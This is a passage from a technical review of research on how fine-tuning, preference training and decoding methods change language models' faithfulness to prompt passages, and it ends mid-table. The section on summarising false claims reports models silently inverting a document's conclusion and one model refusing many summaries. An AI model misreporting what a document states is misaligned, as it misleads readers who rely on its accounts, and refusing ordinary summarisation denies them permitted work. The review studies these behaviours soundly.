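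Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey instructions to use a passage or ignore it. They found the direction between context and memory after layer 16 of this model. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and restored the choice of source by setting the value along that direction by hand. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer at one setting and the memorised answer at the other.

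The fine-tuned model passed on 83% of questions. The ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had never trained on this task, passed on 73%, so it could produce both answers for most questions. The direction also worked well in the pretrained model when the prompt included examples, which suggests that pretrained models can choose between the sources too. Without examples, the pretrained model scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.

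### A thin layer over intact abilities

Researchers can test for erasure more thoroughly in small models whose abilities they have chosen. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) pretrained small transformers on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in an artificial string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

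Models fine-tuned in this way often stopped giving the right number of a's when asked, but they still computed it. A simple linear classifier could read the number from their intermediate vectors, and removing 5 to 15 neurons improved their answers on the old task. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an old ability.

Retraining also restored the old ability to count a's. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b's, and about 3,000 if it had included very little. A comparison model that had not been pretrained to count a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Pretraining on a's therefore gave a large advantage when the model had also practiced counting b's a lot, but only a modest one when it had practiced very little.

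Jain and colleagues then repeated the test with language models that write short, simple stories. They pretrained models to include plot twists on request and fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of stories had a twist, and 30 steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps. Nearly all the percentages they report are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the samples were small.

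Even within the normal range for SFT, the learning rate may determine whether fine-tuning only suppresses an ability or starts to damage it. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at about a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, roughly the range that Lambert gives for SFT. The old abilities remained easy to detect at the lower rate, but at the higher rate the classifier sometimes recovered less, and in one type of model the attention pattern also changed.

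Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in Llama-7B that is closer to copying facts out of a document than counting letters is. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", followed later by a question about what Box F contains. The object comes before the box in the statement, but the box comes first in the question, so the model can't just find a matching run of words and copy what came next.

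Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads that do the task together. Some find the position of the right object, and others attend to that position and fetch the word. To see how much these heads could do alone, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
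|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | not fine-tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads kept 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of heads scored 1% or less. In the arithmetic models, fine-tuning had also added more heads that did the same jobs. When the researchers inserted the outputs of Goat's or FLoat's fetching heads into Llama-7B, it performed as well as the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that SFT can preserve or even improve the mechanism for finding and copying a word. But none of the three models had become worse at the task, and the box task involved no conflict with memory, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model that has stopped copying.

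### Evidence of real loss

There seems to be no published experiment in which different prompts and brief retraining both failed to restore a language model's copying after SFT. SFT may still erase copying in some cases, because some of the experiments that found apparent losses didn't include these tests.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the pretrained Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, could find a planted sentence in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. One fine-tuned version kept this range, but another, trained on much more instruction data, could find the sentence only up to 22,000 tokens. The developers suspect that long training on sequences of 4,096 tokens caused the drop, since an earlier version trained on about a quarter of the data had kept the full range. They left training on longer sequences for future work, so it isn't clear how easily the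 model could recover.

Very narrow training can also make a model answer from memory when its prompt says otherwise. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. One target answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told the model that she lives in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when it still answered from the prompt, the memorised city had become a more likely answer. This shows that a model can use a newly stored fact instead of the context, which could happen without any damage to its ability to copy.

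Chan and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on data that a model could either memorise or predict from context. The models first learned to use the context, then often stopped as they memorised the data. When noise made memorising harder, they kept using the context. The researchers explain this with a model that combines a memory predictor and a context predictor, and learns to use whichever has the lower error on a given input. In that account, the context predictor can remain intact after the model stops using it.

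In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) measured a partial decline in Llama-2-7B's use of examples in its prompt after longer instruction tuning. They gave the model examples of a task with arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Before tuning, accuracy was 66.9% with the correct examples and 36.3% with the swapped ones, a gap of 30.6 points. After 5,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the gap was 18.8 points. The model still used its examples, though apparently less than before, since the uncertainty ranges of the two gaps overlap.

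The same experiment shows that attention patterns alone can't prove an ability survived. He and Hu trained another copy of the model to change its attention as much as possible when the examples changed. Its attention changed almost as much as mathematically possible, but on a harder question-answering test, correct examples still helped no more than incorrect ones.

The clearest case of real loss is theoretical. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention. In pretraining, it learns to estimate the relation between inputs and outputs from examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on one such relation, using prompts without examples, and calculated its squared error when examples were available again:

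| What fine-tuning changes | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | σ² |
| All attention weights | σ² + E |
| Only the weights that compute values | σ² + E/(d + 4)² |

Here σ² is the unavoidable noise, E is the extra error from always answering zero, and d is the number of input variables. Changing all the weights makes the examples useless. Changing only the value weights does very little harm. With ten input variables, the extra error is E/196, about 0.5% of E. The model that loses the ability was trained to the optimum on a single task, whereas instruction tuning normally covers many tasks and stops much earlier.

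## What do preference training and reinforcement learning do to faithful copying?

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually follow SFT and can change a model's use of its prompt more than SFT did, making the model either more or less faithful to it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary preference training made several open models much worse at summarising documents that contradicted what the models had learned. Gupta and Gupta used preference data that favoured the prompt's answer, and models trained on it followed their prompts more often.

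### Summaries of claims that contradict a model's memory

Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in the conclusion they attribute to a large study by many institutions. In one pair, the conclusion is either that the Earth orbits the Sun or that the Sun orbits the Earth. Other pairs concern vaccines, stereotypes about social groups, mathematics and political disputes.

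The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence summary of every document, and a second language model judged whether the summary was faithful. If F is the percentage of faithful summaries, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{claim agrees with memory}} - F_{\text{claim contradicts memory}}$$

A model that is simply bad at summarising would do badly on both kinds of document, so its gap would stay near zero.

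A faithful summary must report the claim at full strength, though it may add a separate note that the claim is wrong. The model is unfaithful if it refuses, weakens "confirmed" to "claims", mixes a correction into the summary, or reverses the study's conclusion without telling the reader (a silent inversion).

The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families. They had a version from each training stage for four of the models. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

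| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled all four gaps. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed them by less than 4 points. At every stage, the models faithfully summarised at least 95% of the documents that agreed with their memory, so the gaps widened almost entirely because the models summarised fewer of the other documents faithfully. For Tulu-3 70B, the share of those other documents summarised faithfully fell from 92.9% to 65.5% with DPO.

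DPO's effect on the 70B model's gap varied widely by topic. It raised the gap from 7.5 to 63.4 points on health, science and social bias, which the researchers group as safety topics, and from 5.7 to 21.0 points on facts and mathematics. The gap stayed near zero on contested questions.

When summarizing false claims on safety topics, the 70B model silently inverted the claim in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. GPT-4o made the same kind of change to a document concluding that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. It wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" this, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated. Zahraei and colleagues say that DPO trains away the hedges that would have made such changes visible. But on these topics the 70B model hedged slightly more after DPO than after SFT (4.9% against 2.3%), so the inversions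 mostly replaced faithful summaries.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in May 2026, had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. On safety topics it refused to summarise 46.6% of the false documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but the reader can see it. The experiment can't show which stage of training caused Claude's gap, because it tested only the finished model.

### How much each stage adds

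A model's gap after DPO includes any gap left by SFT. To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT and then DPO, using Tulu-3's data. The gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, so DPO added 12.1 points and SFT accounts for about 44% of the final gap. This estimate assumes the pretrained model had no gap, which they didn't measure, so SFT's true share could be smaller.

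They did include a pretrained model in a related test, using OLMo-3 7B. They sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished model, then measured how much the document raised the probability of each summary in every earlier version. For a summary y with N tokens and a document x, the score is

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\big[\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y)\big]$$

They then counted how often a faithful summary outscored an unfaithful one of the same document. In every version of the model, the faithful summary scored higher more than half the time. After post-training, the model favoured faithful summaries less often than the pretrained model did on safety topics, with a sharp dip at DPO, but more often on other topics.

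Safety training explains only part of the gap. When the researchers removed training examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or redirects the user, the gap on safety topics after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points. About four-fifths of the gap remained, although they call safety data a primary driver. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

The effect of DPO also depends on what the model has to produce. Zahraei and colleagues used the same documents for three other tasks: answering a question about the study's conclusion, deciding whether the document supports a claim, and extracting the conclusion in the document's own words. Each cell gives the gap after SFT, then after DPO.

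| Model | Summary | Question | Support | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

DPO widened the gap in 13 of the 16 cases. But Tulu-3 8B already had a gap of 26.3 points on questions after SFT, so someone who tested only questions would have attributed the gap to SFT. Extraction is the closest of these tasks to verbatim copying, and three of the four models had only a small gap on it after DPO. The exception was again Claude, with a gap of 45.4 points.

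Much of the damage looks like suppression of an ability the models still have, since some did better when the prompt told them to report only what the document states. This instruction raised GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries of contradicting documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, and that of Tulu-3 70B after DPO from 65.5% to 77.2%. The rate for the final Tulu-3 8B fell from 73.2% to 68.0%. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a single direction from the model's internal vectors turned 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries in a small, hand-picked set into faithful ones.

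### Is a quiet correction a failure?

One of the documents concludes that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs, but stomach sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death. A faithful summary would pass on this dangerous advice, so a parent would be better off reading a summary with the opposite conclusion. On this view, a model that corrects the document without saying so is doing what safety training is meant to teach it.

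Zahraei and colleagues reply that asking what a document claims is different from asking for advice. Suppose a paediatrician uses summaries to check leaflets before a clinic hands them out. If a summary replaces a leaflet's dangerous advice with a recommendation to put infants on their backs, the paediatrician won't see the problem and the leaflet will go to parents. A faithful summary with a separate warning, which the scoring allows, protects both the parents and the paediatrician.

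The objection is stronger against how the scoring treats hedges. "A study claims" is arguably a sensible way to report an implausible finding, but the scoring counts it as unfaithful, just like a reversal. In a test on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37–46% of the posts, but most of these summaries only hedged. Two of the 4,592 total responses, which include those where the models reasoned in writing first, were silent inversions. The very high inversion rates therefore come from artificial documents that state false claims in the language of an authoritative study.

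The results also depend on the model that judged whether each summary was faithful. Five people labelled 100 of the outputs, and their majority verdict matched the judge's every time. But all 100 outputs came from one model, and the judge may be less reliable on other models' outputs.

### Training a model to prefer the passage's answer

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *Context-DPO* to train models to follow passages that contradict their memory. They generated passages from true facts and then swapped in false ones. In one example, the altered passage says that the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The question is who heads the country where Moore is a citizen. The preferred answer is Komšić, with reasoning based on the passage, and the rejected answer is Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts.

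For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, ρ is the frozen starting model, β sets how strongly changes from ρ count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In the Lyon passage, suppose "Lyon" is the preferred answer, "Paris" is the rejected one and β = 0.5. Before training, π and ρ are the same model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Lyon" and halves that of "Paris", the bracket rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. If "Paris" had been the preferred answer, the same change would have raised the loss to 1.10, so training would instead have raised the probability of "Paris" relative to "Lyon". As with SFT, the loss doesn't measure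 whether either answer matches the passage.

Bi and colleagues compared DPO with SFT that used only the preferred answers. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer to questions that depend on a single altered fact.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
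| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

When the models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without a passage, their scores changed by at most about 2 points. The models therefore got better at following context with little loss on this test of factual knowledge.

Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT doesn't teach models the general aim of following the context, but training them to compare a good answer with a bad one does. However, their SFT models behaved so much like the untrained ones that the SFT may have been too weak. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark. SFT raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.3%, nearly as much as Context-DPO, which reached 72.9%.

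Si and colleagues also found that the benefits of Context-DPO didn't transfer well to other tests. On XSum's BBC articles, its score for faithful summaries rose only from 64.2 to 65.2. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages contradict common knowledge, its score fell from 52.0% to 37.5%. Gupta and Gupta, who also trained on Bi and colleagues' preference pairs, found gains on FaithEval in three models, so this training doesn't always lower FaithEval scores. The XSum result suggests that a model trained to give the passage's answer to short questions won't necessarily write more faithful prose.

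### Nine recipes from one starting model

Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways. The table shows the share of decided answers in which each version followed a single false statement that contradicted a known fact.

| Training | Context-following |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, five versions | 56.3–59.5% |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3% |
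| SFT with conflicts, two mixtures | 60.2% and 62.0% |
| DPO on Context-DPO's pairs | 64.6% |

On Bi and colleagues' own benchmark, DPO raised one model's context-following from 58.6% to 96.4%, and four other models also ended above 94%. The preference pairs came from that benchmark, so the training closely matched the test. The gain was only about 9 points on the false statements, which were a new kind of prompt.

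The recipes also differed in their data and amount of training: DPO used three passes over 4,500 pairs, while SFT used two passes over 1,500 examples. The ranking therefore doesn't prove that DPO is a better method than SFT. SFT on examples without conflicts didn't reduce context-following either, which is further evidence that SFT need not harm it.

Four of the five versions of reinforcement learning with GRPO trained on ordinary questions with passages. In the basic version, the score for correct answers, which the training rewarded, rose by 12 points. This training barely improved a different skill, following the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory. The fifth version rewarded the passage's answer in these conflicts, but it gained only 0.8 points in its single run.

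Gupta and Gupta suspected that GRPO couldn't reinforce the context's answer because the models produced it too rarely during training. For 61.3% of the training questions, all eight sampled answers earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. A short round of SFT beforehand made the context's answer appear more often, but the share of such questions stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points. A stronger remedy might still work, since this one left most of the problem unsolved.

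To see what had changed inside the models, Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most in knowledge conflicts. They did this for six of the nine trained versions, and seven or eight of the heads on each list were also on the starting model's list. The heads that mattered most for recalling facts without a passage were entirely different. Surprisingly, most of the conflict heads were not strong induction heads, and the two most influential ranked 188th and 333rd for induction behavior.

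They had also found the direction between context and memory before any training. Subtracting it from the DPO model reduced context-following to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction. In the model trained by SFT on conflicts, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. The subtraction also left more answers undecided, so the model wasn't returning to memory in every case where it stopped following the context. Adding the direction to the untrained model recovered 35% of DPO's gain. Both kinds of training therefore seem to work largely by strengthening something the model already had.

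That starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether the heads and the direction formed during pretraining or SFT. *Rewired or Gated?* found considerable overlap between pretrained and tuned models, which makes it more likely that the heads formed during pretraining.

### The same method with opposite results

The two studies of DPO are consistent once we account for which answers were preferred in their training data. In Bi and colleagues' pairs, the preferred answer was always the one from the passage. Zahraei and colleagues propose that for false or harmful claims, ordinary preference data often rank a faithful summary below an answer that seems more helpful or harmless.

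They didn't count such pairs in the data, so their evidence for this is indirect. They gave Tulu-3's reward model pairs of template responses, one faithful to the document and one not. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of pairs about false facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. When they repeated the test with real model outputs, it showed no significant preference on safety topics.

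Changing the preference pairs gives a more direct test. Zahraei and colleagues reran Tulu-3 8B's DPO stage with 1,119 pairs that preferred faithful summaries of contradicting documents. Without a system prompt, the gap was 10.7 points, about half the ordinary DPO model's 21.6.

However, the SFT model that both versions started from had a gap of only 6.3. It faithfully summarised 88.4% of contradicting documents, compared with 86.7% after the new DPO. The better pairs avoided most of the harm of ordinary DPO but didn't improve on SFT, perhaps partly because this model had much less room to improve than Bi and colleagues' models. The researchers didn't test whether the change made the model less safe or less capable.

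### Rewards for using the evidence

Gupta and Gupta say their negative result applies only to the rewards they tried. They point to Chen and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning on long prompts and added a checkable reward for using the context.

In medicine and law, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, rewarded models for reasoning that the supplied evidence supports. A frozen model compares the reasoning with each piece of evidence and estimates the probability that the evidence supports or contradicts it. The grounding score g is the first probability minus the second, taken from the piece of evidence with the strongest verdict. With the weights they chose, the total reward comes to

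$$r = f + c + (g + 1)$$

where f is 1 if the format is valid and c measures correctness from 0 to 1. Suppose one response is correct but the evidence contradicts its reasoning, with g = −0.6. It earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. A wrong answer with well-supported reasoning, with g = 0.9, earns 1 + 0 + 1.9 = 2.9. GRPO would therefore reinforce the wrong answer over the right one in this pair.

In practice, accuracy improved along with grounding. The researchers trained models on 3,700 intensive-care records to name a patient's heart conditions, and tested them on 1,000 others. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results on a scale up to 100 were:

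| Training | Accuracy of diagnoses | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 47.6 |
| SFT | 49.1 | 36.5 |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 78.2 |

SFT made this model more accurate, but its reasoning became less supported by the patient's record. But SFT improved both accuracy and grounding in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered both in Llama-3.3-70B. Tamo and colleagues measured the grounding gain with the same kind of score they had used as a reward, so some of the gain may reflect reasoning that scores higher without being better supported by the record. Independent human review would show how much of it does.

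Si and colleagues tried to reward faithfulness in longer answers without using a judge. When they rewarded only correct short answers in early experiments, the models tended to copy spans from the passage and lose the ability to write full responses. This resembles the 2019 experiment in which training on labellers' preferences turned a summariser into a copier.

Their solution was to have the model write a long answer and then a short one. The short answer earned a reward if it matched the known answer. To score the long answer, they put it in the prompt in place of the passage and checked whether the model could still answer the question correctly. Training used 10,000 questions that GPT-4o helped write, some with passages that contradicted known facts. Across 11 tasks, including summarisation, the method improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's overall score by 22.6%.

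The reward for long answers checks that the answer still contains the needed fact, but it doesn't penalise additions. If the model wrote "The capital of France is Lyon, which replaced Paris in 1982", a reader could still recover "Lyon", so the answer would receive the full reward despite the invented date.

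## How can training or decoding keep answers tied to the prompt, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model follow its prompt more closely by changing its training data, which weights they train, how software picks each token, or the prompt itself. Each approach has worked on some tests. But a model that relies more on its prompt also repeats more of the prompt's mistakes, so a fair test needs wrong and irrelevant passages as well as correct ones.

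### Training on passages with altered facts

When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, the model almost stopped giving memorised answers. The altered passages enlarged the training set by only a quarter. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers never appeared in training and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, perhaps because the model had been getting some of those right from memory.

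This training assumes that the passage contains an answer. Search systems often supply passages that don't, and a model that has learned to trust every passage may then copy something irrelevant. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, therefore trained on four kinds of prompt:

| Passage in the prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Contains the correct answer | the correct answer |
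| Altered to give a different answer | the altered answer |
| Does not answer the question | the model's own answer without a passage |
| None | the model's own answer without a passage |

The third row is unusual because a developer would normally use the correct answer there too. Li and colleagues found that doing so makes a model more likely to ignore relevant passages. Training on the model's own answer, even a wrong one, doesn't require it to learn a new fact. Each target also ends with a note, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context", that shows how the model classified the passage.

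In one example, an altered passage names the Rolling Stones as the band of Roger Waters and David Gilmour. The pretrained T5 still answered "Pink Floyd", while the trained model answered "The Rolling Stones". In another example, the question was how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage was about Norman art in Britain. The pretrained model still copied "stonework and metalwork" from the passage, while the trained model labeled the passage irrelevant and answered "In museums".

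The method needs a reliable label for whether each passage answers its question. For one dataset, Li and colleagues tried checking only whether the passage contained the answer, but many irrelevant passages passed this check, so they had to add more filters.

It is less clear how far examples with altered facts help outside question answering. Goyal and colleagues added examples like those of Longpre and colleagues to two instruction datasets. In their theory, these should counteract examples whose context repeats what the model already knows, because recalling the stored fact gives the wrong answer in the added examples. On Alpaca, where the additions were 10% of the original data, context-following improved notably on the biographies with swapped names, but not on the test that asks for a famous quotation with a different last word. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. On TULU, the additions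 were only 1% of the original data, and they barely slowed the decline in context-following or changed the SQuAD score.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the SQuAD loss to altered passages, which they say discourage answers that agree with the facts. This may not fully explain the loss, because every SQuAD passage contains its answer and a model that copied more should still find it. Flaws in the altered data may also have contributed. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample of their swapped passages by hand, a human reader picked out the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals.

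### Marking or supplying the context that matters

Wang and colleagues leave the training answers alone and mark the examples that depend on the user's text. To find them, they take a small model that has already been through SFT and measure its attention as it processes each answer. For an answer of N tokens, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_h A_h(i)$$

where A_h(i) is the share of attention that head h, in one middle layer, gives to the user's text at token i. Suppose the highest shares for a three-token answer are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The score is 0.67, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so they add a special token to the end of the instruction. This marked 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, a third public dataset.

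They then fine-tuned three pretrained models on each dataset, with and without the marker. They added the marker to every test prompt for the models trained with it. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, with GPT-4 scoring answers out of 10.

| SFT dataset | Needle recall | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
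| UltraChat | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.78 → 6.23 |

SQuAD scores rose in all nine pairs of runs, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Needle recall rose in six pairs and fell in one, and MT-Bench scores fell in three. Leaving the marker out of ordinary requests might avoid the MT-Bench loss, but the comparison doesn't test this. It also doesn't include passages that contradict the model's memory, so the marker may help less with knowledge conflicts than with finding a planted sentence.

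SFT can also avoid rewarding guesses if the prompt supplies the facts that the model doesn't know. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* by collecting multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law that a pretrained model had answered wrongly, and having GPT-3.5 write the background knowledge for each one. Averaged over three models, accuracy on new questions was 42.8% after training with this background and 35.6% after training on the same questions without it. The one exception was Mistral-7B on questions from the same datasets as its training data, where the background lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 37.2%.

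Ren and colleagues also found support for the third row of Li and colleagues' table when they replaced the correct answers to these questions with the pretrained model's own wrong answers. Models trained on the wrong answers scored 5 to 10 points higher on average than models trained on the correct ones, depending on the type of test. The tests measured knowledge rather than faithfulness, but the results suggest that training a model on unfamiliar answers does more damage than training it on its own mistakes.

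### Training only some of the weights

Goyal and colleagues tried training only the query and key matrices, which determine where an attention head attends, so that the value matrices couldn't absorb facts from the training examples. Context-following improved on the passages about invented world events, but not on the biographies or quotations, and the model could score lower on standard benchmarks.

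Uzunoglu and colleagues compared training whole attention layers, including the value matrices, with training only the feed-forward layers. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy after attention-only training was 2.2 points higher with helpful documents, 2.9 points lower with no documents, and 12.0 points lower with misleading ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that attention-only training protects the facts already stored in a model. But it evidently doesn't teach the model when to use those facts instead of a document.

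### Adjusting the probabilities during decoding

Context-aware decoding requires no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\text{new logit}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with}}(y) - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without}}(y)$$

Here y is a possible next token, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

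$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so a token gains if the passage made it more likely. For the Lyon passage, with invented probabilities and α = 1:

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passage | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability without it | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ratio | 40 | 0.61 |
| First row times ratio | 16 | 0.36 |
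| New probability | 98% | 2% |

Ordinary decoding would favour "Paris". But the passage made "Lyon" 40 times more likely, and the adjustment makes "Lyon" nearly certain. With α = 0.5, "Lyon" would get 84%.

The formula for context-aware decoding has no term for whether the passage is correct. Suppose a discharge letter contains a typing error that turns a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg. Without the letter, the model gives the usual 5 mg a probability of 98% and 50 mg a probability of 2%. With the letter, the probabilities are 70% and 30%. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 raises the probability of 50 mg from 30% to 90%, and would do the same if the doctor had meant 50 mg.

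The adjustment can also amplify the influence of irrelevant text. If a passage about the weather in Lyon raises the probability of "Lyon" from 1% to 5%, the adjustment raises it further, to 22%. Only a passage that leaves the probabilities unchanged is sure to have no effect.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, six of them only pretrained, and the table shows three of the eight. The first two columns give accuracy on Natural Questions with swapped and with original passages. The last column gives an automatic score for the factual consistency of XSum summaries.

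| Model | Swapped passages | Original passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, pretrained | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 47.7 → 66.4 |
| GPT-Neo-20B, pretrained | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 42.2 → 63.3 |
| FLAN-T5-11B, instruction-tuned | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

In the first column, the right answer is the false name in the passage, so the gains also mean that the models repeat errors more readily. The benefit is clearer in the summaries. With ordinary decoding, the model's summary of an obituary of the Irish actor Mick Lally called him Pat and gave his age as 82, neither of which the article supports. With the adjustment, the model wrote that Lally, best known for *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, had died in hospital on Tuesday.

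FLAN-T5 gained much less from the adjustment and did slightly worse on original passages. Its developers had included Natural Questions in its instruction tuning, so it already answered well from these passages. Its high starting scores are therefore weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

The method also helped with the famous quotations, where altered training data had not. LLaMA-30B gave the requested last word 50.6% of the time with the adjustment and 25.8% without it. For this test, Shi and colleagues treated the instruction as the context and the opening of the quotation as the question, so the adjustment favoured words that the instruction made more likely. The method can therefore strengthen the influence of any part of a prompt that a developer can separate from the rest. However, it requires running the model a second time for every token, and it needs access to the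 model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### Instructions and quotations

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to answer only from the document. Current models often comply, but Zahraei and colleagues found that a similar instruction made the final Tulu-3 8B slightly less faithful.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with six other remedies on 11 models. The test passages were either relevant or irrelevant, and some of the relevant ones contradicted the model's memory. A model scored a point if it gave the answer in a relevant passage, or if it gave the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with no passage.

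For prompting, they prepared 12 prompts for each dataset and chose among them for each model. Prompting, fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' four kinds of prompt, and Jin and colleagues' method of switching off memory heads each brought nearly every model to a perfect score on single-sentence false statements. All three helped much less on Natural Questions and on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset with real claims and evidence from the web. A method that works almost perfectly on one-line statements about capital cities may therefore help little when the model has to read a real document.

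On these two harder datasets, the average benefit of each remedy over all types of passage was close to zero, because gains on one type came with losses on another. The following combinations were among the best on Natural Questions, in the sense that no other combination beat them on both measures:

| Model and remedy | Followed relevant passages | Kept its answer despite irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
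| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning | 74.2% | 46.3% |
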